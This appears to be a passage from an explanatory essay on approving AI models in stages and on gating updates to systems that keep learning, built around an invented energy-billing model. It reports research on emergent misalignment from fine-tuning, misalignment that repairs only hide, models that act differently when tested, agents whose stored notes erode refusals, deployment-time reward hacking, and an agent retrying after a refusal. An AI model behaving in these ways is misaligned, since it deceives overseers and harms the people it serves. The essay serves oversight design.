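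The result assumes that the failure rate stays constant, the test resembles real use, nobody changes the software, and the observer has no other relevant knowledge. The last assumption is rarely quite true. Some aircraft systems are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and an observer with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours of testing without failure before expecting a 50% chance of another billion. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble over how to represent ignorance, but point out that this can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the testing needed and the testing that is practical.

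For staged access, the formula is most useful for judging the size of the next step. Suppose a developer has seen 3,000 clean tasks. The chance that the next 300 are also clean is 91%, but for the next 30,000 it is 9%. If the model goes to customers who run a million tasks, the chance of no failures is about 0.3%. A record that easily justifies adding a few more users gives almost no support for a public release, because public use will quickly involve far more tasks than the record covers.

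### What breaks the calculation

These figures assume independent trials, but test tasks are often similar to one another. Suppose 3,000 trials consist of 100 basic tasks in 30 versions each, with different names and numbers. If the model always treats the versions alike, the tester has only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. If the results agree only partly, a standard approximation divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of versions and $\rho$ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 3,000 trials count as about 440 independent ones, and the limit is about 0.7%. A clean record can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because there are no failures to compare.

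Tests that are easier than real use can distort the estimate even more. If the test leaves out a kind of case that makes up 5% of real use, the model could fail every such case and still have a perfect test record. Its real failure rate could then be as high as just over 5%, however many thousands of trials the tester ran. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment, and that when they wrote, nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. For a model that learns quickly, the environment includes any examples users put in the prompt, so the trials need to include them too.

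Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them (see the section on testing before wider access). Even a million clean tests of such a model would show only that it rarely fails in tests. This is a strong reason to collect trials from real work where mistakes would do little harm, rather than from a laboratory.

A change to the system, even one meant to improve it, is another problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair could make software worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the repaired version for a long time without trouble. Trials of the old version may still be informative, but each counts for less than a trial of the new one.

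Finally, a clean record only means that nobody noticed a failure. If reviewers notice 60% of bad failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 600, not 1 in 1,000. In general the limit is $3/(nd)$, where $n$ is the number of trials and $d$ is the share of failures that reviewers notice. Few organisations measure $d$, and it probably falls as reviewers get tired or start to trust the model.

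### Using evidence from before the trials

Hardly anyone evaluates a new model in complete ignorance. The developer may know how its predecessor behaved, how the new model did in other tests, or how well the same training method has worked before. Littlewood and Strigini's approach can include such knowledge. In the simplest version, the observer treats it as equivalent to $b$ clean trials and needs only the remainder:

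$$n = \frac{3}{p} - b$$

Suppose last year's model did 20,000 similar tasks without a serious failure, and the developer decides that a tenth of this experience carries over. Then $b$ is 2,000, and the new model needs 1,000 clean trials instead of 3,000 to reach 1 in 1,000, which could save months.

The limit could also be wrong by a factor of three, because if none of the old experience carries over, 1,000 clean trials support a limit of only 3 in 1,000. The developer has no good way to check the figure of a tenth, because there is no agreed measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Littlewood and Strigini raised this objection in 1993, and it is at least as serious for two language models.

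In the invented case, if the predecessor stayed at 10 tasks even with the examples, it may have caused no serious harm because it wasn't capable of causing any. Its clean record would then be very weak evidence about how a more capable successor will behave. For example, a model that can't work out how to change a payment system won't change it wrongly, but a successor that can work it out might.

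A developer's general track record doesn't help much either. If a training method has produced a safe model in all $n$ previous uses, and the observer initially knew nothing about its success rate, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five successes that is 86%. It takes 98 successes in a row to reach 99%, and no developer has released that many frontier models. The calculation also assumes that the new model is comparable to the earlier ones, which is hard to defend when the new model has just behaved unexpectedly.

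Evidence about the model's surroundings is usually safer to rely on than evidence about its behaviour. If the model has no permission to delete files, or the company can restore every file from a backup the model cannot reach, the company doesn't need to know how careful the model is. Older industries use this approach because they cannot show by testing that a system's failure rate is very low. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Guidelines for British nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, assumed that safety-critical software would never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the safety had to come from separate mechanisms.

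### Why people trust too early

People rarely do these calculations before relying on a system. They watch it handle a few cases and guess how it will handle others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses, covering 79 kinds of task from mathematics to law. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds, and used it to estimate what people would expect from eight real models.

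They scored each model by how well these expectations matched its actual answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, with 0.569 out of 1. The researchers then gave wrong answers 99 times the weight, to represent someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure that it is right. GPT-4 then came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a far smaller model, came first with 0.392. This can happen when a correct answer makes people too confident about other questions. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

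The ranking is weak evidence, because only 0.013 separates first from last. The level of the scores is more worrying. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, a score of about 0.38 means that people's estimated confidence in a model's wrong answers was a little over 60%, and this was true of all eight models. People seem to be bad at telling where any model will fail. The study is limited because participants saw only one earlier answer, the final comparison used predicted beliefs instead of real ones, and the models are now old. People were more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one, so visible failures do correct trust, but rare failures seldom do because people seldom see them.

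Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people gave Claude Code, the company's programming agent, more freedom over months of real use. Claude Code asks permission before each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. People who had used it fewer than 50 times used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

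This could reflect justified trust, growing carelessness, or neither. Manual approval is the default, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen and might have been more trusting from the start. The agent may also deserve the trust. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

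Anthropic's main reply to the worry about carelessness is that experienced users also interrupt the agent more. New users stopped it in about 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic thinks users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves every action has less reason to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the same data less weight, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

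The data don't show whether users interrupt in time, which is what matters. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could still miss the one action in 1,000 that wipes a database. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more correcting.

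There is better evidence that skill helps after something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into errors or failed tests, novices still reached a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. The paper counts someone as an expert if they know the subject of the task, whether or not they have used the tool before. An accountant may therefore rescue a bookkeeping script on their first day with the tool, while someone with 750 sessions may be unable to fix errors in an unfamiliar subject. This supports choosing supervisors for their knowledge of the subject, but gives much less support to relaxing supervision because someone has used the tool for a long time.

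Other research suggests that people often approve requests out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of requests, though this indicates poor oversight only if many of those requests were bad.

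*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do, with some reports involving both. Because the paper covers only cases that went wrong, these numbers can't show how risky automatic approval is. They do show that asking for permission doesn't protect users who can't tell what they are approving, such as a short, routine-looking command that runs a script that could do anything.

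### A probation plan for the 12-to-68 model

Suppose an energy supplier wants to use the model for billing complaints, with the 40 worked examples always in its prompt. Before starting, the company lists what counts as a serious failure: the model exceeds its permissions, shows one customer's data to another, destroys a record that staff cannot restore, or claims to have done work it hasn't. A wrong sum in a draft doesn't count, because the model gets about a third of its tasks wrong and staff expect to correct them.

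| Step | What the model may do | How staff check it | Cases needed without a serious failure | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies and suggest corrections to accounts | Read every case before using it | 60 | 5% |
| 2 | Correct account records that staff can restore | Review every case within a day | 300 | 1% |
| 3 | Also prepare replies and refunds of up to £50 | Approve each one before it goes out | 3,000 | 0.1% |
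| 4 | Send those replies and refunds alone | Review a random tenth afterwards | No further step | Depends on the sample |

The count starts again at each step, because suggesting a correction and making one can go wrong in different ways. A serious failure at step 3 counts even if staff catch it before anything goes out. Refunds and replies should also have separate counts, since Vafa's results suggest people are poor judges of whether success at one task carries over to another.

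At five minutes a case, the reviews take about 5, 25 and 250 hours. Most of that time therefore falls just before the model gains the power to do things that staff can't undo, which is where the company should want it. Most useful work can begin well before then. In Anthropic's data from business customers and other developers, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible.

People don't seem to start with the safe work when they choose what to delegate. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a study by Stanford's SALT Lab of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. In over half, people delegated something consequential, meaning it affected others or was hard to undo. Advice to staff therefore won't be enough, and the company has to enforce the order of the steps through the model's permissions.

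The plan also needs to check how many serious errors the reviewers catch. Each week, a manager could add some cases with deliberate serious errors to the ones under review. If reviewers catch 80% of them, step 3 needs 3,750 cases instead of 3,000. Twenty planted cases would give only a rough estimate of that percentage, so the manager should combine the results from successive weeks. If the rate starts to fall, shorter shifts will probably help more than reminding reviewers again to be careful.

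The rules for moving the model back down should be as definite as the rules for moving it up:

- After any serious failure, the model goes back one step. Staff find the cause, and the count for that step restarts at zero.
- If the model hides or misreports what it did, it goes back to step 1, because every other count depends on honest records.
- If reviewers reject more than 45 cases in a block of 100, it goes back one step even without a serious failure. A model that still gets 32% wrong would trigger this rule by chance in fewer than 1% of blocks.
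- If anyone changes the model, its tools or its 40 examples, promotion stops until the company has decided how much of the old record still applies.

Someone outside the billing team should apply these rules. By step 3 the team will depend on the model, and demoting it would send hundreds of cases back to people who are already busy.

Demotions will probably happen. With no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 17% chance that a model with 60 clean cases will complete 300 more without a failure. After 300 clean cases, the chance of completing 3,000 more is 9%. Good prior evidence would improve those odds, and a very reliable model may never be demoted. But the company should plan for failures and make sure the early ones happen where a backup can repair the damage.

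Step 4 is less safe than it looks because the volume is high. If the model handles 30,000 cases a year and fails seriously in 1 out of 1,000, there will be about 30 serious failures a year, and the random tenth that is reviewed will include only about three of them. The £50 limit on refunds therefore has to remain after promotion. It limits the total loss more than the 3,000 reviews do, and it works even if the statistics are wrong.

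One could object that the plan is too slow, since a competitor using automatic approval will have handled 30,000 cases before the supplier finishes counting. Anthropic argues that, in general, requiring people to approve every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety. The fatigue research supports this for long-term use, which is why step 4 replaces approval with sampling. But in the 3,000 cases before that step, the approvals provide evidence of how often the system fails. A company that skips them may be lucky, but it won't know whether its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 500 until failures occur.

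However long the model has behaved well, the company should require a person's signature for any action where a single mistake could bankrupt it. Changing every customer's prices at once is an example. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is too high for such actions, and showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without a failure, or 250,000 hours of review.

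## Approving a system that goes on learning after release

All the approvals described so far cover one version of a system, but a system that goes on learning after release will no longer be the version that testers examined. Suppose the energy supplier from the previous section spends 250 hours reviewing its billing model, then lets it send refunds on its own and keep notes on every case. After a month, the notes may cover a thousand cases, and the model once needed only 40 examples to go from 12 tasks to 68. The company's evidence is good, but it is about an earlier version than the one now sending refunds.

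If the supplier forbade all learning after release, the model would repeat mistakes that staff had already corrected and would lack information about next month's tariff. To avoid these problems by letting the model learn, the supplier has to approve later changes to the system as well as the system it first releases.

### Sutskever's student

Sutskever expects the most capable systems to do much of their learning after release. He told Patel in 2025 that the term "artificial general intelligence" and the success of pre-training had led people to expect a finished system that can already do every job. But people have a foundation of skills, lack most knowledge and learn each job by doing it. He compares the system to an eager 15-year-old who would go out to become a programmer or a doctor, and its release would include a period of trial and error. The developer would have to decide at what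 stage of its learning to release it.

Patel pointed out that copies of such a model could learn many jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The combined model might in effect become superintelligent without anyone improving its design. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, though he found its speed hard to predict. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

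Sutskever's company originally planned to build superintelligence directly, without selling weaker products first. This approach lets researchers ignore day-to-day competition. Patel objected that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them and corrected the failures they noticed. Sutskever replied that even the direct plan would end in a gradual release, and that plans differ only in what a company releases first.

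He had also come to give more weight, over the previous year, to releasing AI early and in steps. He thought that people, including most AI researchers, couldn't really imagine much more powerful systems until they saw them, and that seeing them would make companies and governments more careful. He was less definite about whether this would change his own company's plans.

Sutskever's argument works for a system that keeps learning, since people can be impressed or alarmed by any version of it. Patel's argument is weaker here. An aircraft's design stays the same between flights, so a year of safe flights is evidence about the next one, but a model that has learned for a year may have lost the behaviour that made its first months safe. If the copies pool their experience, a bad lesson learned by one reaches all of them. Gradual release would therefore have to apply to each substantial update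 as well as to the first version.

### A model that writes its own training notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, an MIT method in which a model helps to train itself. The model reads new material, writes notes on it and is fine-tuned on the notes. The researchers then test the model without the material. If its score improves, reinforcement learning rewards it for those notes, so it learns to write notes that it learns more from.

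They tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on short passages of text, asking questions after taking the passage away:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

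After two rounds of reinforcement learning, with 50 passages in each, the model wrote better notes than GPT-4.1 did. But as it took in one passage after another, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is a problem for approval because an update that can erase facts might also erase a habit of refusing dangerous requests.

SEAL's best-known figure, 72.5%, comes from a second experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and simplified puzzles from an early version of ARC. The model chose how to train on each puzzle's examples instead of writing notes. It could, for instance, rotate the examples or change the number of training rounds. It proposed five training recipes for each of only eight test puzzles, and 29 of the 40 recipes led to a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, 8 of 40 did. With the examples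 only in its prompt, the model solved none of the puzzles.

The 72.5% figure is the share of training recipes that worked, although a column in Mint reports that the model solved over 70% of the puzzles. The researchers had also picked puzzles that this model could solve with the right training, and it solved all eight with a recipe designed by people. So the puzzle experiment shows that a small model can learn to choose good training settings, which is much less than teaching itself to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The experiment with text passages is better evidence about learning after release. In that experiment, training on a single short passage and the model's own notes raised its score by about 14 points.

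### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

New training material can also change how a model behaves on subjects it never mentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code that the user had neither asked for nor been warned about. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

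Fine-tuning on code does not always have this effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found no such change after training on secure code. Bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. In a control from the original study, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the trained model seemed to behave well. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the flaws in the code mattered more than the flaws themselves.

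The share of misaligned answers after training on bad advice varies widely. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. More than 95% of the model's answers were aligned before this training, and more than 40% were misaligned afterward. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary chat data into the bad advice, and only one of its six models clearly showed the effect, with 18% of its answers misaligned.

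Wang's group attributes the effect to characters, or personas, that a model learns in pre-training. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning and found a pattern that is normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, the fine-tuning strengthens a character who would write insecure code, along with that character's other habits. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) credits Soligo and colleagues with showing that a model learns this kind of broad change more easily than a narrow one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the effect as erosion of the alignment that earlier training had produced.

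The persona account gives developers a pattern to monitor. In Wang's experiments, this pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code.

About 120 examples of secure code seemed to repair the damage, reducing misaligned answers to 0.1%. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that repairs like this can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations. The models passed the usual tests but still gave misaligned answers when a question contained cues from the insecure-code training.

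Mixing good data with bad had the same weakness. When insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. That rose to 25.0% when the instructions asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, and was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, recipes for poisonous fish dishes made up a fifth of the training data. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data also became misaligned when test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

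These experiments used deliberately bad data, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites Minder and colleagues' objection that narrow datasets are an unrealistic stand-in for full training. A company's own records are unlikely to contain 20% sabotaged work. But they mix good work with bad, and standard tests missed the problem in these experiments when the data was mixed in that way. A developer testing an update should therefore include questions on unrelated subjects that are worded like the new material.

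### Learning through stored notes

A model whose weights stay fixed can also become less safe as it accumulates notes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a programming agent built on a large Qwen model before and after it had stored strategies from its earlier work. Its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Such changes are harder to measure during real work, because the work changes too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) followed agents handling a stream of emails and found that unsafe behaviour increased in agents with memory and in agents without it. The emails had changed, so memory could not explain the whole increase. The researchers therefore saved read-only copies of the memory after different amounts of experience and gave every copy the same test cases. The energy supplier could do this easily by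 saving the model's notes each week.

A developer that compares each version only with the one before can also miss a slow decline. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. No single comparison would cause alarm, but after 50 generations only $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, of the original compliance is left.

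### An update gate

An update gate is an approval gate for changes to a system already in use. The energy supplier could run one in five steps.

1. Freeze the new version. One copy of the model can learn from corrected cases all week, but the copy that deals with customers must not change. The frozen version includes the notes, prompt, tools and settings as well as the weights, because a change to any of them could alter what the model does.
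2. Test it on fresh cases. Staff should draw these after the freeze, so that nobody could have adjusted the update to fit them. They should include ordinary complaints, tasks that earlier versions did well, requests the model ought to refuse, and unrelated questions worded like the new material.
3. Compare it with two other versions, the one in use and the first one the company approved. All three should get the same cases, so that an easy batch doesn't look like progress. Suppose the new version resolves 74 of 100 complaints and the current one 70, but the new one refuses only 90 of 100 improper refunds, compared with 97 for the first approved version. If the company has set a minimum of 95, it rejects the update, although the model has got better at its main job.
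4. Release it to a few customers. The new version might handle a random 2% of complaints, with staff approving each refund before it goes out.
5. Keep the old version ready. Staff should be able to switch back within minutes and restore the old notes along with the old weights. They also have to remove the material that caused the trouble, or the next update may learn the same thing again.

Switching back doesn't recover refunds the new version has already sent, which is why the fourth step keeps the numbers small. The gate protects only the copies the company controls. Customers who can fine-tune the model can bypass it, which is one more reason for a developer to withhold fine-tuning at first.

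### How repeated testing lets bad updates through

A test that works well for one update can fail over a series of them. Suppose every proposed update is unacceptable and each independent test wrongly passes 5% of them. The chance that at least one gets through in 20 updates is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

With weekly updates for a year, the chance of approving at least one unacceptable update is 93%. This is the worst case because it assumes that every update is unacceptable, when most are presumably harmless. If only one update in five is unacceptable, the chance over 20 updates is 18%, still far above the 5% that the company may think it accepted.

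A company can solve this by setting a limit on the total chance of error and dividing it among the tests. If it plans exactly 20 updates, it can allow each test a 0.25% chance of passing a bad one. The chance of passing at least one bad update is then at most $20 \times 0.25\% = 5\%$, even if the tests are not independent.

A company that doesn't know how many updates it will make can use allowances that shrink quickly enough for their sum never to exceed 5%. For update number $r$, one such allowance is

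$$\delta_r = 0.05 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

This works because $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, however many terms are added. A smaller allowance $\delta_r$ requires more evidence. To show that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a version must complete about $1{,}000 \times \ln(1/\delta_r)$ cases without a serious failure, an extension of the rule of three.

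| Update | Allowance for a wrong pass | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 3,500 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 4,900 |
| 5th | 0.12% | 6,700 |
| 20th | 0.0076% | 9,500 |
| 52nd | 0.0011% | 11,400 |

The requirement grows slowly, but it applies to every update. Twenty updates require about 155,000 cases, or nearly 13,000 hours of review at five minutes per case. Combining the same learning into four larger updates reduces this to about 20,000 cases and 1,700 hours. If that is still too much for a billing department, the supplier should update less often, find a way to check cases automatically, or let new versions only prepare refunds for staff to approve.

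Rejected updates also count against the allowances, because otherwise a team could keep submitting slightly different versions of an update until a bad one passed by luck.

### Continual validation

In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, published in October 2026, Sun, Zeng and Wang turned shrinking allowances into a complete update gate. They study AI analysts, which are agents that analyse data and decide, for example, whether a new product feature works. They want to limit false positives, such as launching a feature that achieves nothing. A small change can greatly increase these errors. In one case they cite, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 raised an agent's estimated false positive rate from 8.2% to 78.0%.

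Under their method, called continual validation, anyone can propose an update, including the analyst itself. The validator freezes the new version, simulates new datasets in which the right answer is "no effect", and runs the new version and a fixed reference analysis on them. It accepts the update only if a cautious upper estimate of the false-positive rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. The shrinking allowances limit the chance of ever accepting a version above that rate to 0.5%, however many updates people propose. Combining the two figures gives

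$$0.0452 + (1 - 0.0452) \times 0.005 \approx 0.05$$

so each later decision has at most a 5% chance of being a false positive, provided the real data match one of the simulated scenarios.

The researchers tested two analysts. One decided whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance to the body, and the other decided whether to launch a feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 20 times with each rule for accepting updates. The table gives the share of runs that ever put into use a version with a false-positive rate above 5%.

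| Rule for accepting updates | Drug products | Shopping app |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 60% |
| Accept if performance seems to improve | 100% | 95% |
| Use the same fixed benchmark each time | 20% | 0% |
| Choose from a list of settings tested in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows the risk a company takes when it accepts updates because they improve results. An analyst that claims success more often will find more of the real effects, so it seems to improve even as its false positives increase. In one run with the shopping app, this rule let through a version with a false-positive rate of 81.7%.

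Choosing from a list was as safe as continual validation but much less useful, because it left no room for new ideas. It achieved 52% and 80% of the statistical power (the ability to detect real effects) of an ideal selection rule, while continual validation achieved 82% and 96%. In one run, Claude proposed checking the app's data every day, which would have raised the false-positive rate to about 17%. After the validator rejected this, Claude proposed a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence.

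The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the validator simulates. In the drug example, accepted versions kept the rate at or below 5% in at least 666 of 690 other scenarios, and the worst rate was 5.8%. That is reassuring for drug studies, where statisticians know roughly what can vary. It is less reassuring for a general assistant, because nobody can list the situations it will meet and "no harm" is much less clear as a right answer than "no effect".

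The proof also assumes that a version can't tell simulated studies from real ones. This is reasonable for the analysts in the experiments, because fixed code made their final calculations, but doubtful for models that recognise tests. Finally, an accepted version is not allowed to carry memories from one study to the next until its successor passes validation. The system therefore learns in steps, as it would with the supplier's gate.

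### Plans for change in medical devices

Regulators of medical devices already approve some changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Changes to a device on the market generally require another application, which suits a metal implant better than software that improves with data. In 2019, the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan, which would let it approve certain changes ahead of time.

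With such a plan, a maker asks permission for future changes in its original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) describes the final rules of December 2024, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is a later version from August 2025. A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. This table applies them to an invented device and to the billing model:

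| Part of the plan | Program that reads chest X-rays | Billing model |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining on images from new makes of scanner | Learning new tariffs and corrections by staff |
| Method | Tests on images from other hospitals, with a minimum accuracy for each scanner | The update gate, with limits set in advance |
| Impact | Accuracy might fall on older scanners | The model might forget old tariffs or allow improper refunds |

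The maker can then introduce the listed changes without a new application for each one. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that other changes may still need a new application. Teaching the X-ray program to diagnose another disease would probably need one.

RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most makers of AI devices had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and called this a "missed opportunity". Part of the reason may be that a maker can only ask permission for changes it foresees.

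This approach would suit the energy supplier well. Its model has one job, so the company can list what the model may learn and require new approval for anything else, such as a new tool or a higher refund limit. Sun and colleagues suggest that continual validation could provide the testing method for such plans.

Approving planned changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, suits a general model much less well. A device has a stated medical use, while a general model's users may teach it anything, so its developer can't list the changes in advance. A planned change in one subject may also alter behaviour in all the others, as the insecure-code experiments suggest. A plan for a general model would therefore have to include tests far outside the planned change and a list of dangerous abilities that no update may add. It would also need somebody with the FDA's power to refuse approval,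 but the leading AI companies mostly approve their own models.

### Whether deployed systems should keep learning

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that continual learning should be normal for reinforcement-learning systems that still receive a measure of success after release. The world is too complicated for any training phase to cover, and it keeps changing, partly because of what the system itself does. A system that ignores this feedback therefore performs worse than it could. The paper makes an exception for solved problems, such as checkers.

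One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. It collects feedback on each version for an hour and a half to two hours before the next update. In one case, this training led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Another example is Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, which began learning from live results in 2021 and brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year.

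These are real successes, but in both cases feedback comes quickly and most mistakes do little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. But a billing model that learned from customers' ratings might start giving refunds simply because they please customers. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports a similar problem, which it calls deployment-time reward hacking, in tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lyft ran extensive experiments before it introduced its system worldwide, and its engineers acknowledged that it is hard to trust an algorithm that updates itself.

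Cursor's method already consists of separate releases, so it could include an update gate. But at Cursor's pace, 20 updates take only 30 to 40 hours, so the problem of repeated testing arises within two days. Fast cycles make sense when the worst a bad version can do is annoy people for two hours. Such cycles would be reckless for a model that can move money or change access rights, unless automatic tests were good enough to replace the reviewers.

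A second paper with the short title *Position* (Goemans et al., 2026), by a mostly Google DeepMind team, argues that regulation and company policies depend too much on testing a model before release. Such tests miss capabilities a model gains later from more computing time, better tools or access to restricted data. Continual learning would add to these gains, and a safe model might also drift into unsafe behaviour if someone fed it malicious data or it forgot its safety training.

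They want to keep the existing tests but add monitoring after release, along with rules for the companies, the systems built on a model, the agents and the cloud services that run them. They also recommend that developers ask what people with given resources could get out of a model within a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. That question suits a fast learner because the answer may differ greatly between one day and six months.

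The paper argues convincingly that a rule applying only above a certain amount of training compute would miss a small model that becomes dangerous through a year of learning in one specialised job. But it says little about how to monitor a model that keeps learning, and it concedes that some of its proposals face serious practical and legal barriers.

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, starts from the same problem in his column for Mint but would rely on liability. A model that learns from every document in a law firm could become very good at finding loopholes for criminals, and one that learns in a hospital could learn how to kill patients undetected. Matthan wants whoever deploys such a model to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had taken every precaution. The developer would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning.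 Its liability would end once it had done so, just as an electricity company's responsibility ends at the customer's meter.

There is a good case for holding the deployer, here the law firm, strictly liable. The firm decides which documents the model reads, and the developer may never see them. Strict liability would also give the firm a reason to run an update gate without waiting for a regulator to design one.

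The electricity comparison is less convincing. Current is the same whatever appliance someone plugs in, and an electrician can find faulty wiring. The effect of new training material depends heavily on the developer's model, which the firm can't easily inspect. If ordinary-looking documents made the model misaligned on an unrelated subject, the firm would pay for harm it had little chance of foreseeing. A small firm might also be unable to compensate the victim.

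Matthan would exempt developers from liability only after they have built safeguards that withstand later learning. The evidence from Dubiński's group suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, so for now developers would remain liable under his rule too.

A fairer rule would hold whoever controls an update responsible for it. The law firm should pay if it chooses the material and puts the new version to work without testing it. If the developer combines lessons from thousands of customers and sends everyone the result, the developer should pay, because no single customer could have tested or refused it. Where both have a part, the update gate's record of who proposed, tested and signed the change would help a court divide the cost.
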